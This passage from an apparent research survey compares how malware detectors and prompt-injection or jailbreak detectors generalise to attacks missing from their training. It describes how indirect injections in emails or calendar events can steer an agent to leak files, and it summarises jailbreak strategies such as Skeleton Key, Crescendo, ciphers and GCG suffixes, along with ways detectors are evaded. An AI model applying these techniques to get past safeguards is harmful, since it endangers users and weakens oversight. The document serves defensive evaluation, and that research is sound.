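L is the loss, which measures how wrong the detector's output is, and P(x) is the set of disguised versions of x that the generator can produce. The first term is the loss on the most misleading disguise in that set. No term covers disguises outside P(x), so any protection against another generator is a by-product of the training.

Most of the studies below rerun each generator against the finished detector. This is a harder test than a held-out set of stored variants because the attack adapts to the detector. But a low attack success rate still applies only to the generator used in the test.

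### Three generators for Windows programs

Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, trained MalConv, the network that reads a program's raw bytes, with three generators. One replaces machine instructions with equivalent ones, another moves blocks of code within the file, and the third adds bytes to the end. They then disguised 100 malicious programs that were not in the training data and counted how many scored below the alarm threshold, which was set for a false positive rate of 0.1%. The table gives these attack success rates as percentages, along with the detection rate for undisguised malware.

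| Generator used in training | Rewriting attack | Moving attack | Appending attack | Undisguised malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 90 | 84 | 96 |
| Rewriting | 10 | 81 | 83 | 95 |
| Moving | 15 | 14 | 65 | 95 |
| Appending | 16 | 66 | 30 | 90 |
| All three | 13 | 14 | 21 | 91 |

Training on each generator's attacks cut that generator's success rate by more than half. Training on moved code lowered the success rate of moving attacks by 76 percentage points, but lowered the rate for appending attacks by only 19. A developer who tested only with moving attacks would have seen a 14% success rate and missed the 65% rate for appending attacks.

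Protection can also transfer much better in one direction than the other. Training on moved code protected against rewriting almost as well as training on rewriting did. But training on rewriting gave little protection against moved code and no measurable protection against appended bytes. With only 100 test programs, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but these gaps are much larger.

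A detector trained on all three generators did well against all three. Lucas and colleagues then attacked it with a separate toolkit of changes, such as renaming sections of the file. The detector classified 49% of these disguised programs correctly, up from 23% for the original detector, so the training gave partial protection against unfamiliar disguises.

Training on many random variants of a disguise can protect much less against that disguise than training on variants chosen to mislead the detector. When Lucas and colleagues trained a detector on randomly chosen code moves, the success rate of attacks that move code fell from 90% to 78%. Training on moves chosen to mislead the detector lowered it to 13%. Training on random appending lowered the success rate of appending attacks by only about five percentage points.

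Training on more aggressive examples can also make a detector worse. For the results in the table, the appending generator added at most 1% to a file's size during training. When Lucas and colleagues included additions of up to 5%, the detector caught only 17% of undisguised malware at the same false positive rate, and all three attacks succeeded 94% of the time.

### Cheap examples that may not be real programs

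Generating working disguised programs is slow. Lucas and colleagues used more than 140 parallel workers, and one pass through the training data still took between one and ten days. Training would be much faster if developers could alter the numbers that a detector receives without checking that a working program matches them.

Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues tested this shortcut on text, network traffic and Windows malware in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022). In each domain, they trained one model on unrealistic examples that were quick to make and another on realistic ones, then attacked both models with the generator used for the realistic examples. For malware, a realistic example took 45 seconds to make and the fastest unrealistic kind took 0.002 seconds. The table shows the percentage of realistic attack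 examples that each model classified correctly.

| Data | No extra training | Cheap examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| News topics | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Botnet traffic, Neris | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Rbot | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Botnet traffic, Virut | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

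Training on unrealistic examples protected fully against realistic attacks for botnets (networks of hijacked computers), partly for text and not at all for Windows malware. In the text case, the unrealistic examples introduce misspellings, while the realistic ones replace words with synonyms.

For malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues also tried a generator that follows known rules about program files, such as that the number of individual imported functions cannot exceed the recorded total. All its examples obeyed the rules, but training on them left accuracy at 75.8%, slightly lower than before. Increasing the number of quickly generated examples from 1,500 to 6,000 also made no difference. In the text experiments, models trained on four times as many misspelled examples still did worse than those trained on synonyms.

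The malware comparison has one weakness. The detector was a random forest, but the generator that uses the least compute needs a neural network to guide it. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore built that generator's examples against a separate neural network, and some of its failure may come from the mismatch between the two models.

### Newer tests on Android and Windows

Two studies from 2026 also test detectors with generators that were not used in training. In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) hardened seven Android detectors with each of two generators, APG and REPLICANT. Both generators add code fragments from harmless apps to malicious ones. APG always adds the fragment that looks most useful at that moment, while REPLICANT learns a strategy by trial and error.

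*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) studies a Windows detector that turns each program into an image. The first generator, PGD, changes pixel values directly, so its output need not correspond to a working program. The second, MalGuise, alters the program file itself and keeps the program working. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of the generator used in training and the other generator.

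| Detector | Training generator | Success of training generator | Success of other generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, average of seven | REPLICANT | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| Android, average of seven | APG | 35.6 | 62.4 |
| Android, random forest | APG | 7.8 | 77.4 |
| Android, DRMD | APG | 12.2 | 86.4 |
| Windows, image-based | PGD | 3.2 | 13.8 |
| Windows, image-based | MalGuise | 5.1 | 100 |

Training on APG made the random forest look secure against APG, which evaded it only 7.8% of the time, but REPLICANT evaded it ten times as often. The same pattern appeared with DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning. These gaps are wider than the one Lucas and colleagues found after training on moved code, even though APG and REPLICANT use the same collection of fragments and differ only in how they select them.

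REPLICANT was the better generator to train on, on average, but it did not protect every detector well against APG. After training on REPLICANT, HCC, one of the seven detectors, let through 18.2% of REPLICANT's attacks and 51.2% of APG's. Hardening also lowered the average F1 on unmodified apps in the first test month from 0.80 to 0.75.

In the Windows study, neither kind of training protected against the other generator. Training on PGD did not help against MalGuise, which succeeded 13.8% of the time afterward, compared with 12.9% before any adversarial training. This agrees with the older study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, in which training on easily generated malware examples also failed. PGD's 100% success rate after training on MalGuise is less worrying in practice, because an attacker needs a program that runs and PGD produces only an image.

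Li and colleagues also tested their detector against a stronger version of the attack it was trained on. After training on small pixel changes, it missed 3.2% of attacks of that size but 75.9% of attacks with changes up to four times as large. Lucas and colleagues had found better transfer from weaker to stronger attacks. Training on attacks that moved code and added at most 1% to a file's size cut the average success rate of code-moving attacks from 90% to 20% across size limits of 1%, 3% and 5%.

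### What two generators need to have in common

Dyrmishi and colleagues looked for an explanation by measuring whether two generators change the same example in the same direction. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. The similarity between low-compute and realistic generators was 0.88 to 0.97 for botnets, but only 0.39 for Windows malware.

The malware generators also changed different features, whereas both botnet generators made their largest change to the same one, the number of bytes sent from one network port. A model that stopped relying on that feature would resist both botnet generators. Among the malware generators, the one that needed the least computation changed nearly all of the 24,222 features by small amounts, and the rule-following one changed only features describing how often each byte value occurs. The realistic generator also altered many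 features related to imported functions, and its changes were far larger on average.

Direction and size don't fully explain the results, because the two text generators scored 0.89 and 0.92 for similarity and made changes of similar size, yet protection transferred only partially. Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute this to coverage. In the model's internal representation, the misspelled sentences clustered more tightly than the sentences with synonyms, so training on them missed some areas. Training on the synonym generator also protected against a second synonym generator, raising accuracy on offensive tweets from 18% to 45%.

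Lucas and colleagues explain the partial transfer between moving and appending in a similar way. Both generators insert blocks of bytes chosen to mislead the detector, though in different parts of the file. When the moving generator made one pass over each training program, the success rate of appending attacks fell from 84% to 79%. With up to ten passes, which gave the generator more chances to choose misleading bytes, the success rate fell to 55%.

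McFadden and colleagues kept the attack strategy the same and changed the available fragments to isolate the role of the features. They trained the detectors with REPLICANT using half of the fragments. REPLICANT's success rate was 8.7% when it attacked with that half and 91.3% when it could use all of them. Testing on held-out disguised apps built from the same half would not have revealed this failure.

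Results on many generators can therefore overstate robustness if the generators are similar. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) tests a detector of manipulated images on eight attacks, most of them versions of one gradient-based method. After training on one version, FGSM, the detector averaged 99.8% accuracy on the other gradient-based attacks, but its F1 was 0.84 on TIPIM, a less similar attack.

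The number of generated examples matters less than their variety. Rullo, whose Windows experiment with 57 families appeared earlier, added generated variants to the training data and tested on real malware. For the family Vflooder, MalConv caught one of ten test samples before this training. It caught all ten after training on five variants from one generator, but only four after training on 49 variants from another. It also caught four after training on the combined 55 variants from three weak generators. These tests are tiny, the family was chosen as an extreme case, and some of the gain may come from flagging more files of every kind. When Rullo trained on variants from all the generators together, the false positive rate rose from under 1% to above 10% for three families.

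### Learning the disguise or the malware beneath it

A detector can resist a generator's disguises without getting better at recognising malicious behaviour. For example, a hypothetical detector adds up weights, as Drebin does, and flags an app if the total is above zero. An app's malicious behaviour contributes 5 points, and each of ten harmless-looking features subtracts 2. If an attacker adds any three of these features, the total falls to −1 and the app is not flagged.

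Suppose the training generator can add only the first five features. Training might reduce their weights to zero, but the other five would still subtract 2 points each, so an attacker could still evade the detector by adding three of them. Training could instead raise the weight of the malicious behaviour to 21, which would keep the total positive even if the attacker added all ten features. Both detectors would get a perfect score against the training generator, but only the second also works against other disguises. The first may be roughly what happened to the Android detectors that failed when REPLICANT gained new fragments, although McFadden and colleagues did not examine their weights.

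A detector can also learn to use the disguise as a shortcut. If only malware in the training data carries a certain disguise, the detector can flag the disguise and ignore the rest of the program. Lucas and colleagues reduced this risk by disguising harmless programs too. They also warn against training on many versions of a few programs, because a detector could memorise the bytes that the generator never changes and use them to recognise each program. They prepared 126,009 programs for disguising, whereas earlier work had used 200.

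Packing compresses or encrypts a program's code. Malware authors use it to hide code, but legitimate developers also use it to shrink downloads and protect their work. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) notes that most packed files in its training data were malicious, so a detector could learn to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. To test for this, the experiment applies the same packer to both harmless and malicious test files and scans them again. A detector that treats packing as a sign of malware would flag the harmless files too.

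Different disguises can share features that a model can learn. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) reports that models trained on a varied set of packers also recognised packing by tools that were not in their training data. This helps analysts decide which files to unpack, but they still have to find out whether the program inside is malicious.

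## Do detectors of malicious prompts show the same gap?

Detectors of malicious prompts show the same gap as malware detectors. They score almost perfectly when the training and test prompts come from the same data sets, but worse when researchers leave a whole data set out of training. In a test with 18 data sets, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. Detectors also get worse over time, although in a ten-month test on jailbreaks they declined much less than Android malware detectors did.

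### What the attacks look like and what detectors read

Jailbreaks usually come from the model's own user. In a prompt injection, an attacker writes instructions meant to override the ones the model is supposed to follow. The injection is indirect if the attacker hides them in material, such as an email, a web page or the description of a calendar event, that the model reads while working for someone else. An AI agent that reads the event might forward a private file to the attacker without the user noticing.

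A detector screens prompts or documents before the language model acts on them. Some detectors use only the text. The simplest of these count words and short strings of characters, while others are small language models fine-tuned to output a probability of attack. Other detectors use the language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds the results, much as Drebin does with the features of an app. Probes take little compute, but they need access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have.

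### Leaving out one data set at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 public data sets. About 47% of the prompts are malicious, including plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections hidden in emails and tool outputs, and attempts to make a model reveal a password. The benign prompts come from sources such as emails from the energy company Enron and collections of ordinary instructions. For each prompt, the main probe uses 4,096 activations from the last layer of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, taken at the end of the user's message.

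Fomin scored the probes with ordinary five-fold cross-validation and then with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which meant training a probe on all the data sets but one, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each data set. Two password-extraction data sets had the same set-up and counted as one, so there were 17 rounds.

With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when the tested data set was left out of training. A randomly chosen benign prompt therefore scored higher than a randomly chosen attack in 8.8% of cases instead of 0.4%. The table compares this result with those for three Gemma and Qwen models.

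| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, data set left out | Reported gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Part of the drop may come from how Fomin calculated the lower AUC. It pools the scores of 17 probes, which may not be on the same scale. The best threshold for a held-out data set ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. An attack scored by one probe could therefore rank below a benign prompt scored by another, even if each probe ranked its own data set well. But ranking also worsened within single data sets, where one probe gives all the scores. The AUC was 0.994 on SafeGuard but only 0.655 on BIPIA, a collection of injections hidden in emails, tables and code.

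Six of the data sets have official test sets. For these, Fomin compared a probe's accuracy on new prompts from a source in its training data with its accuracy when that source was left out of training. The table gives both as percentages.

| Data set | Share of attacks | Source in training | Source left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
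| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples of prompts, so the gaps are approximate. Deepset's official test set has only 116 prompts, so a 2.5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

Mosscap contains only attacks, so the lower accuracy on it means more missed attacks. The miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. On Enron, which contains only benign emails, the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

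A high cross-validation score also doesn't show which new data sets a detector will do badly on. The probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-2B had almost the same AUC in cross-validation. Both were then tested, without training on any of it, on InjecAgent, a set of injections placed in the output of software tools. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the Qwen probe caught none.

Leaving out one data set can still leave similar attacks in the training data, because different data sets can cover the same attack family. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both contain plain harmful requests. When Fomin left out both at once, accuracy on them fell from 71% to 45%. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by at most one point more than leaving out single data sets, so training on one data set in those categories apparently did little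 to help detect attacks from the others.

### Recognising where a prompt came from

After the two password data sets are merged, six of the 17 data sets contain only attacks and five contain only benign prompts. A detector can therefore label every Enron email correctly by recognising its formatting, without learning anything about attacks. This can't fully explain the gap, because the gap still averaged 12.5 points on five data sets that mix attacks with a substantial share of benign prompts.

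Fomin tested whether the activations contain enough information for this shortcut by training a separate classifier to identify each prompt's data set. It was right for 96.6% of prompts. Guessing at random among the 18 data sets would be right 5.6% of the time, and always choosing the largest one about 14%.

This classifier used the activations after a sparse autoencoder had converted them into a much longer list of features, most of which are zero for any given word. The autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, with about 47 active at a time. Many of them respond to a recognisable topic or style, such as role-play, which makes them easier to interpret than raw activations. A classifier that used the raw activations was still 89.1% accurate.

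These results show that the shortcut is available, but not that an attack detector uses it. Fomin therefore measured how strongly each feature's weight in the detector depends on any single data set. Let w<sub>j</sub> be the weight of feature j after training on all the data sets, and w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> its weight after training without data set i. The feature's retention is

r<sub>j</sub> = min<sub>i</sub> ( w<sub>j</sub><sup>(−i)</sup> / w<sub>j</sub> ).

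A retention near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever data set is left out. If leaving out one data set reduces a weight from 2.0 to 0.06, the retention is 0.03. Fomin found a feature with a retention of 0.03, which lost almost all its weight without the jayavibhav data set.

Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 were on Gemma-3-27B. The count on Llama would fall to 7 with a cut-off of 0.3 and rise to 28 with a cut-off of 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on benign prompts, so a developer who checked only that ratio would have taken them for good signs of an attack.

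A feature can have low retention without being misleading. A feature that responds to a rare but real attack technique will also lose its weight if the only data set containing that technique is left out.

### Seven remedies that did not close the gap

If the 14 features caused the gap, a detector without them should do better on held-out data sets. When Fomin removed them, the average AUC on held-out data sets that contain both attacks and benign prompts went from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features carry much of the same information, so the detector's decisions hardly changed. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

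Fomin also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data. The table shows how much each one changed the overall result on held-out data sets, in percentage points. Fomin tested the last one on Gemma-3-27B and the others on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Remedy | Change |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that a second network cannot tell the data sets apart | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best reveal the data set | −1.75 |
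| Give small data sets more weight | −1.0 |
| Give small data sets slightly more weight | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack the same weight | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign prompts within each data set | 0.0 |
| Set the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these changes comes close to eight points. The list is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard probe already balanced attacks and benign prompts overall, and Fomin did not tune the methods exhaustively.

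Removing the 16 directions had large effects that mostly cancelled out. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. The directions that identify a prompt's data set therefore seem to overlap with those that separate attacks from benign prompts, so removing one kind of information also removes some of the other.

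Missing training examples may be another, simpler cause of the gap. A detector trained without any injections hidden in tables may not have learned to recognize them, and reweighting the existing data can't supply them.

### From jailbreak templates to plain requests

*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* split 43,523 prompts from nine sources, first at random and then by source, and found much larger drops than Fomin did. The first three classifiers in the table use word or character counts, and the other three are fine-tuned language models. The false positive rates are derived from the published precision and detection rates, and are rough because the test on new sources has only 100 benign prompts. All figures are percentages.

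| Classifier | Detection rate, random split | Detection rate, new sources | False positive rate, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 94.1 | 6.0 | 0 |
| LightGBM | 95.9 | 26.0 | 3 |
| Support vector machine (words) | 95.5 | 27.0 | 7 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 95.5 | 47.9 | 19 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 97.1 | 66.5 | 22 |
| Mamba-130M | 95.6 | 97.5 | 41 |

Mamba-130M, an apparent exception, had an F1 of 0.981 on the new sources. A detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.985, because 97% of that test set is malicious. Mamba flagged about 41% of the 100 benign prompts in that set, compared with about 4% on the random split. It had probably also seen material from the "new" sources, because its training included disguised jailbreak prompts that the researchers made from the mixture of all nine sources.

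The researchers also trained Gemma on the random mixture and tested it on the five sources that the other split holds out. Its F1 was 0.997, compared with 0.795 when its training data excluded those sources. This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of familiar sources, because the mixture's training set would contain about 70% of the prompts from those sources, including many of the test prompts.

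The shift between the training and test sources is unusually large. The four training sources are collections of jailbreaks, while the five test sources include AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist mostly of plain harmful requests. A classifier that has learned the typical phrases of jailbreak templates will find few of them in a plain request.

Detectors also miss attacks when the shift goes the other way, from mostly plain requests in training to jailbreaks in testing. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on 800 benign prompts and 800 harmful ones, most of them plain requests, and tested it on their twelve jailbreak families. The probe ranked prompts well in cross-validation on the training data. With the threshold set for 5% false positives, its average detection rate across the twelve families was between 40% and 71%, depending on the language model. On three of the four models,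 it caught at most 0.2% of attacks from the family that appends a special suffix to the request.

### Holding out a jailbreak method

Fomin's data sets differ in format and topic as well as attack method. Applying many methods to the same requests helps isolate the effect of the method. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 35 jailbreak methods and 300 harmful requests. They trained probes on the activations of five language models to predict whether each jailbreak would succeed.

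When the training and test sets both contained every method, the probes were more than 80% accurate on three of the models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. Guessing would be right half the time. Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. On four of the models, average accuracy fell to between 41% and 64%, depending on the type of probe. On Ministral-8B, which had no explicit safety training, it was between 74% and 79%.

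A probe can score below 50% accuracy on a held-out method without ranking the attempts backwards. A threshold that suited the training data can be badly placed if the held-out method succeeds much more or less often than the training methods.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods succeed through different features of the prompt. This is a problem for a detector that relies on those features, but detecting attacks is a different task from predicting which ones succeed. A detector must also flag failed jailbreaks, and methods that succeed for different reasons may share signs of malicious intent that it could use.

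### Familiar attacks in an unfamiliar format

A detector can also miss an attack whose exact wording was in its training data if the attack appears in a different kind of text. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors on BIPIA and on the tool outputs of two benchmarks for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. At a false positive rate of 1%, one of them, PIGuard, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo.

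Liu searched PIGuard's public training data and found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, which helps to explain the high score. The data also contain 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu inserted into the τ-bench outputs, but only as short standalone prompts. Inside the tool outputs, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks that used those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the attacks that used the other nine. Nine instructions are too few for a precise comparison, but there is no sign that training on the wording helped.

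A detector from Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. It was trained on inputs that look like the output of an agent's tools, and Liu found no attacks from either benchmark or from BIPIA in its training sources. It caught 82.2% of the injections in AgentDojo and all of those in τ-bench, but only 37.7% of those in BIPIA. Across all the detectors, the rankings on BIPIA and AgentDojo were almost unrelated.

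### Misses with confident scores

Missed attacks would matter less if detectors gave them uncertain scores, because a person or a larger model could then check them. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* tests a system that uses a second model in this way. LightGBM scores each prompt between 0 and 1, and the system passes prompts that score between 0.35 and 0.65 to Mamba. On the new sources, 72% of the attacks scored below 0.35, so the system let them through without checking them with Mamba.

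In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied the scores that three released detectors, ProtectAI-v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, gave to attacks they missed. Biswas set each detector's threshold to produce 1% false positives on one benchmark and kept it fixed across attack types. The table gives the miss rates in per cent.

| Attacks | ProtectAI-v2 | Prompt Guard 2, large | Prompt Guard 2, small |
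|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark used to set the threshold | 55 | 53 | 84 |
| Standalone jailbreaks | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| Harmful content injected into documents | 65 | 22 | 90 |
| Harmless-sounding instructions injected into documents | 69 | 69 | 97 |

The instructions in the last row override the model's task without asking for anything dangerous, for example by telling it to reply in code or in emoji. The table shows that one threshold can give very different miss rates on different types of attack. The false positive rate also rose, from 1% to between 3% and 40% on ordinary documents. The table does not show a fall from a good benchmark score, because all three detectors already missed more than half of the attacks on the original benchmark.

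Biswas also reports that the detectors' average confidence that a missed attack was benign was at least 0.99 in every case with enough misses to measure it. The low thresholds largely explain this figure. They were between 0.004 and 0.028, so every missed attack scored below 0.028, and the average confidence could not have been lower than about 0.97. These detectors give scores close to zero to nearly all benign prompts and to many attacks, so an operator can't read a low score as a low probability of attack.

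### One request with many suffixes

Public attack sets can also be less varied than their size suggests. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed this in the suffix family that their linear probe missed. The 500 prompts they sampled per language model from a released set all contain the same request and differ mainly in the suffix, so we can't tell from results on this set whether a detector would do equally well or badly on other requests.

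They therefore built a second set with 850 different requests, each combined with the released template and one of the released suffixes. The results hardly changed. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known benign and harmful prompts, caught 11.2% of the new set on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, compared with 11.4% and 0.2% of the original set. Without the suffixes, it caught 93.5% and 96.9% of the same requests, so the suffixes were hiding the requests from the detector.

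The single request had not distorted the result here, but the researchers needed the second set to find that out. If such a set is split at random, the same request also appears in both training and test data. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection detectors, prevents this kind of overlap by keeping every paraphrase and disguised version of an example on the same side of the split.

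### Ten months of jailbreaks

Researchers need dated prompts to measure how a detector's performance changes over time. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assembles 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from only 76 templates. Piet and colleagues took these from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favouring those with many votes or fast-growing vote counts, and put a different harmful request into each. The dates are therefore based on a simulation of each template's popularity, not on records of its use. Most of the other 900 jailbreaks come from online forums and prompt-sharing sites.

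Piet and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. The increase is large in relative terms but small compared with that for Android malware, where Haque and colleagues saw the miss rate pass 50% within three years.

The shorter period explains some of the difference. The way Piet and colleagues built the data set probably explains more, because a template can keep appearing for months after it becomes popular. Many of the later jailbreaks may therefore be new variants of known families, combining an old template with a new request. With so few templates, the result may also depend on a handful of them.

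### Training a detector on its own labels

Kan and colleagues kept their Android detectors up to date by retraining them each month with correct labels, which would take people a lot of work to produce. Piet and colleagues tried to avoid this work with self-training. Each week, the current detector labels that week's prompts as jailbreaks or benign. They then add the prompts to the training data as if those labels were correct, and train a new detector on all the data so far to use the following week. People label only the first month's prompts. The table gives detection rates in per cent over the whole period.

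| Training | At 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0 | 95.8 |
| Weekly retraining, correct labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Weekly retraining, detector's own labels | 99.8 | 99.7 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, self-training cut the miss rate from about 4% to 0.3%, as much as training on correct labels did. Piet and colleagues attribute this to how slowly jailbreaks change. If next week's jailbreaks look much like this week's, the current detector labels nearly all of them correctly, and the next detector, trained on those labels, learns from the small differences.

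Self-training needs enough human-labelled data at the start and frequent updates. When people labelled only the first week of data, a detector retrained weekly on its own labels caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than one that was never retrained. When updated every two months, it caught 96.3%. Retraining on correct labels kept the detection rate at 99.7% or higher in both cases.

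Retraining on only the most uncertain prompts also made the detector worse. After a full month of labelled data, a detector retrained on the 10% of prompts with the least certain scores caught 96.8%, compared with 98.0% for the unchanged detector. A similar selection helped a great deal in the Android experiment by Kan and colleagues, where the selected apps came with correct labels. Self-training instead relies on the detector's own verdicts, which are most likely to be wrong for the most uncertain prompts.

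The good results apply to a narrow range of attacks. Piet and colleagues limited the data set to human-written, single-message jailbreaks that fit any harmful request. They also assumed that attackers do not know about the detector. An attacker who knew that the detector learned from its own verdicts could try to corrupt its training data by sending prompts that it would mislabel.

The self-trained detector caught 12% of prompts from GCG and 9% from AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from the data set. GCG searches for a string of characters, often meaningless to a reader, that makes a model comply when added to a request. AutoDAN evolves jailbreak prompts. If such prompts started to arrive, self-training would probably not correct these misses, because the detector would label about nine in ten of the prompts as benign and then train on those labels.

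To find attacks of this kind, Piet and colleagues propose a slower check based on what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. When a prompt gets a harmful answer, a language model separates the jailbreak from the request. The system then combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests and raises an alarm if the answers cover at least five kinds of harm. This check caught 59% of the GCG prompts and 40% of the AutoDAN prompts. On the main data set, it caught 81.5% of jailbreak attempts at 1% false positives, compared with 99.8% for the self-trained detector. They therefore suggest using the check to find new attacks, which human analysts can examine and add to the training data.

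## How have defences trained on generated jailbreaks fared outside their generator?

Defences trained on generated jailbreaks have blocked most attacks in automated tests, even when the attacks used disguises absent from the training data. They have done less well against people who could keep adjusting an attack until it worked. The best evidence comes from two defences that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, helped develop. One is trained on imitations of a few observed jailbreaks, and the other on synthetic examples based on a written list of rules.

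### One jailbreak and a thousand imitations

In 2024, Peng and colleagues tested a way to block new kinds of jailbreak soon after their first use. They protected three language models, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, with Llama Guard 2, a language model that checks prompts before the main model answers. They gave the defence one successful prompt for each of six jailbreak strategies. For each prompt, another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, summarised the strategy and wrote 1,000 new prompts that applied it to other harmful requests. They call this step jailbreak proliferation. They then fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of benign prompts.

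When the researchers trained only on the observed jailbreaks, repeated to keep the training set the same size, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time. When they trained with 1,000 imitations per strategy, the rate was about 1.3%. Both figures are averages over two test sets, one with the original strategies and one with altered versions. If the two sets count equally, the altered attacks succeeded at most about 2.6% of the time after training with the imitations.

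Some of the imitations were not attacks. One was supposed to ask for bomb-making instructions but instead asks for a device that warns a community of an emergency, and it is still labelled as a jailbreak in the training data. A filter can learn to block such a prompt only from the text around the request, so these mistakes encourage it to rely on the template.

### Six strategies and their altered versions

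Peng and colleagues ran the original strategies on 100 harmful requests they had not used in training, and the altered strategies on another 100.

| Strategy | Version in training | Altered version |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request until the target answers it | Also translates words, inserts random characters and misspells sensitive words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or Python script to be completed | Hides it in a paragraph to be completed |
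| Skeleton Key | Tells the model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing | Also tells it to begin by agreeing |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model giving harmful answers | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Leads a conversation to the harmful topic over several turns | Encodes the user's messages in base64 or in "leetspeak", which swaps letters for digits |
| Cipher | Encodes the request in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes | Uses Morse code |

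Each altered version keeps the method of a strategy in the training data, so none is a new attack family. Some of the changes were also not new to the filter. ReNeLLM, too, translates words, inserts random characters and misspells sensitive words, so the filter could learn to recognise these changes from ReNeLLM prompts before they appeared in PAIR prompts. The researchers had also added a fixed sentence to each example in the many-shot prompts, stating that the message was safe, to get the prompts past Llama Guard 2. A filter that learned to spot this sentence could catch a many-shot prompt of any length.

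Fine-tuning cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%, averaged over the three models. So 0.4% of the initial success rate remained for the original strategies and 6.4% for the altered versions, which is 16 times as much. This factor is approximate because 0.4% corresponds to at most about seven successful attempts, given 100 requests per strategy and three models. Both percentages are also relative to the success rates before fine-tuning, which may have differed between the two sets.

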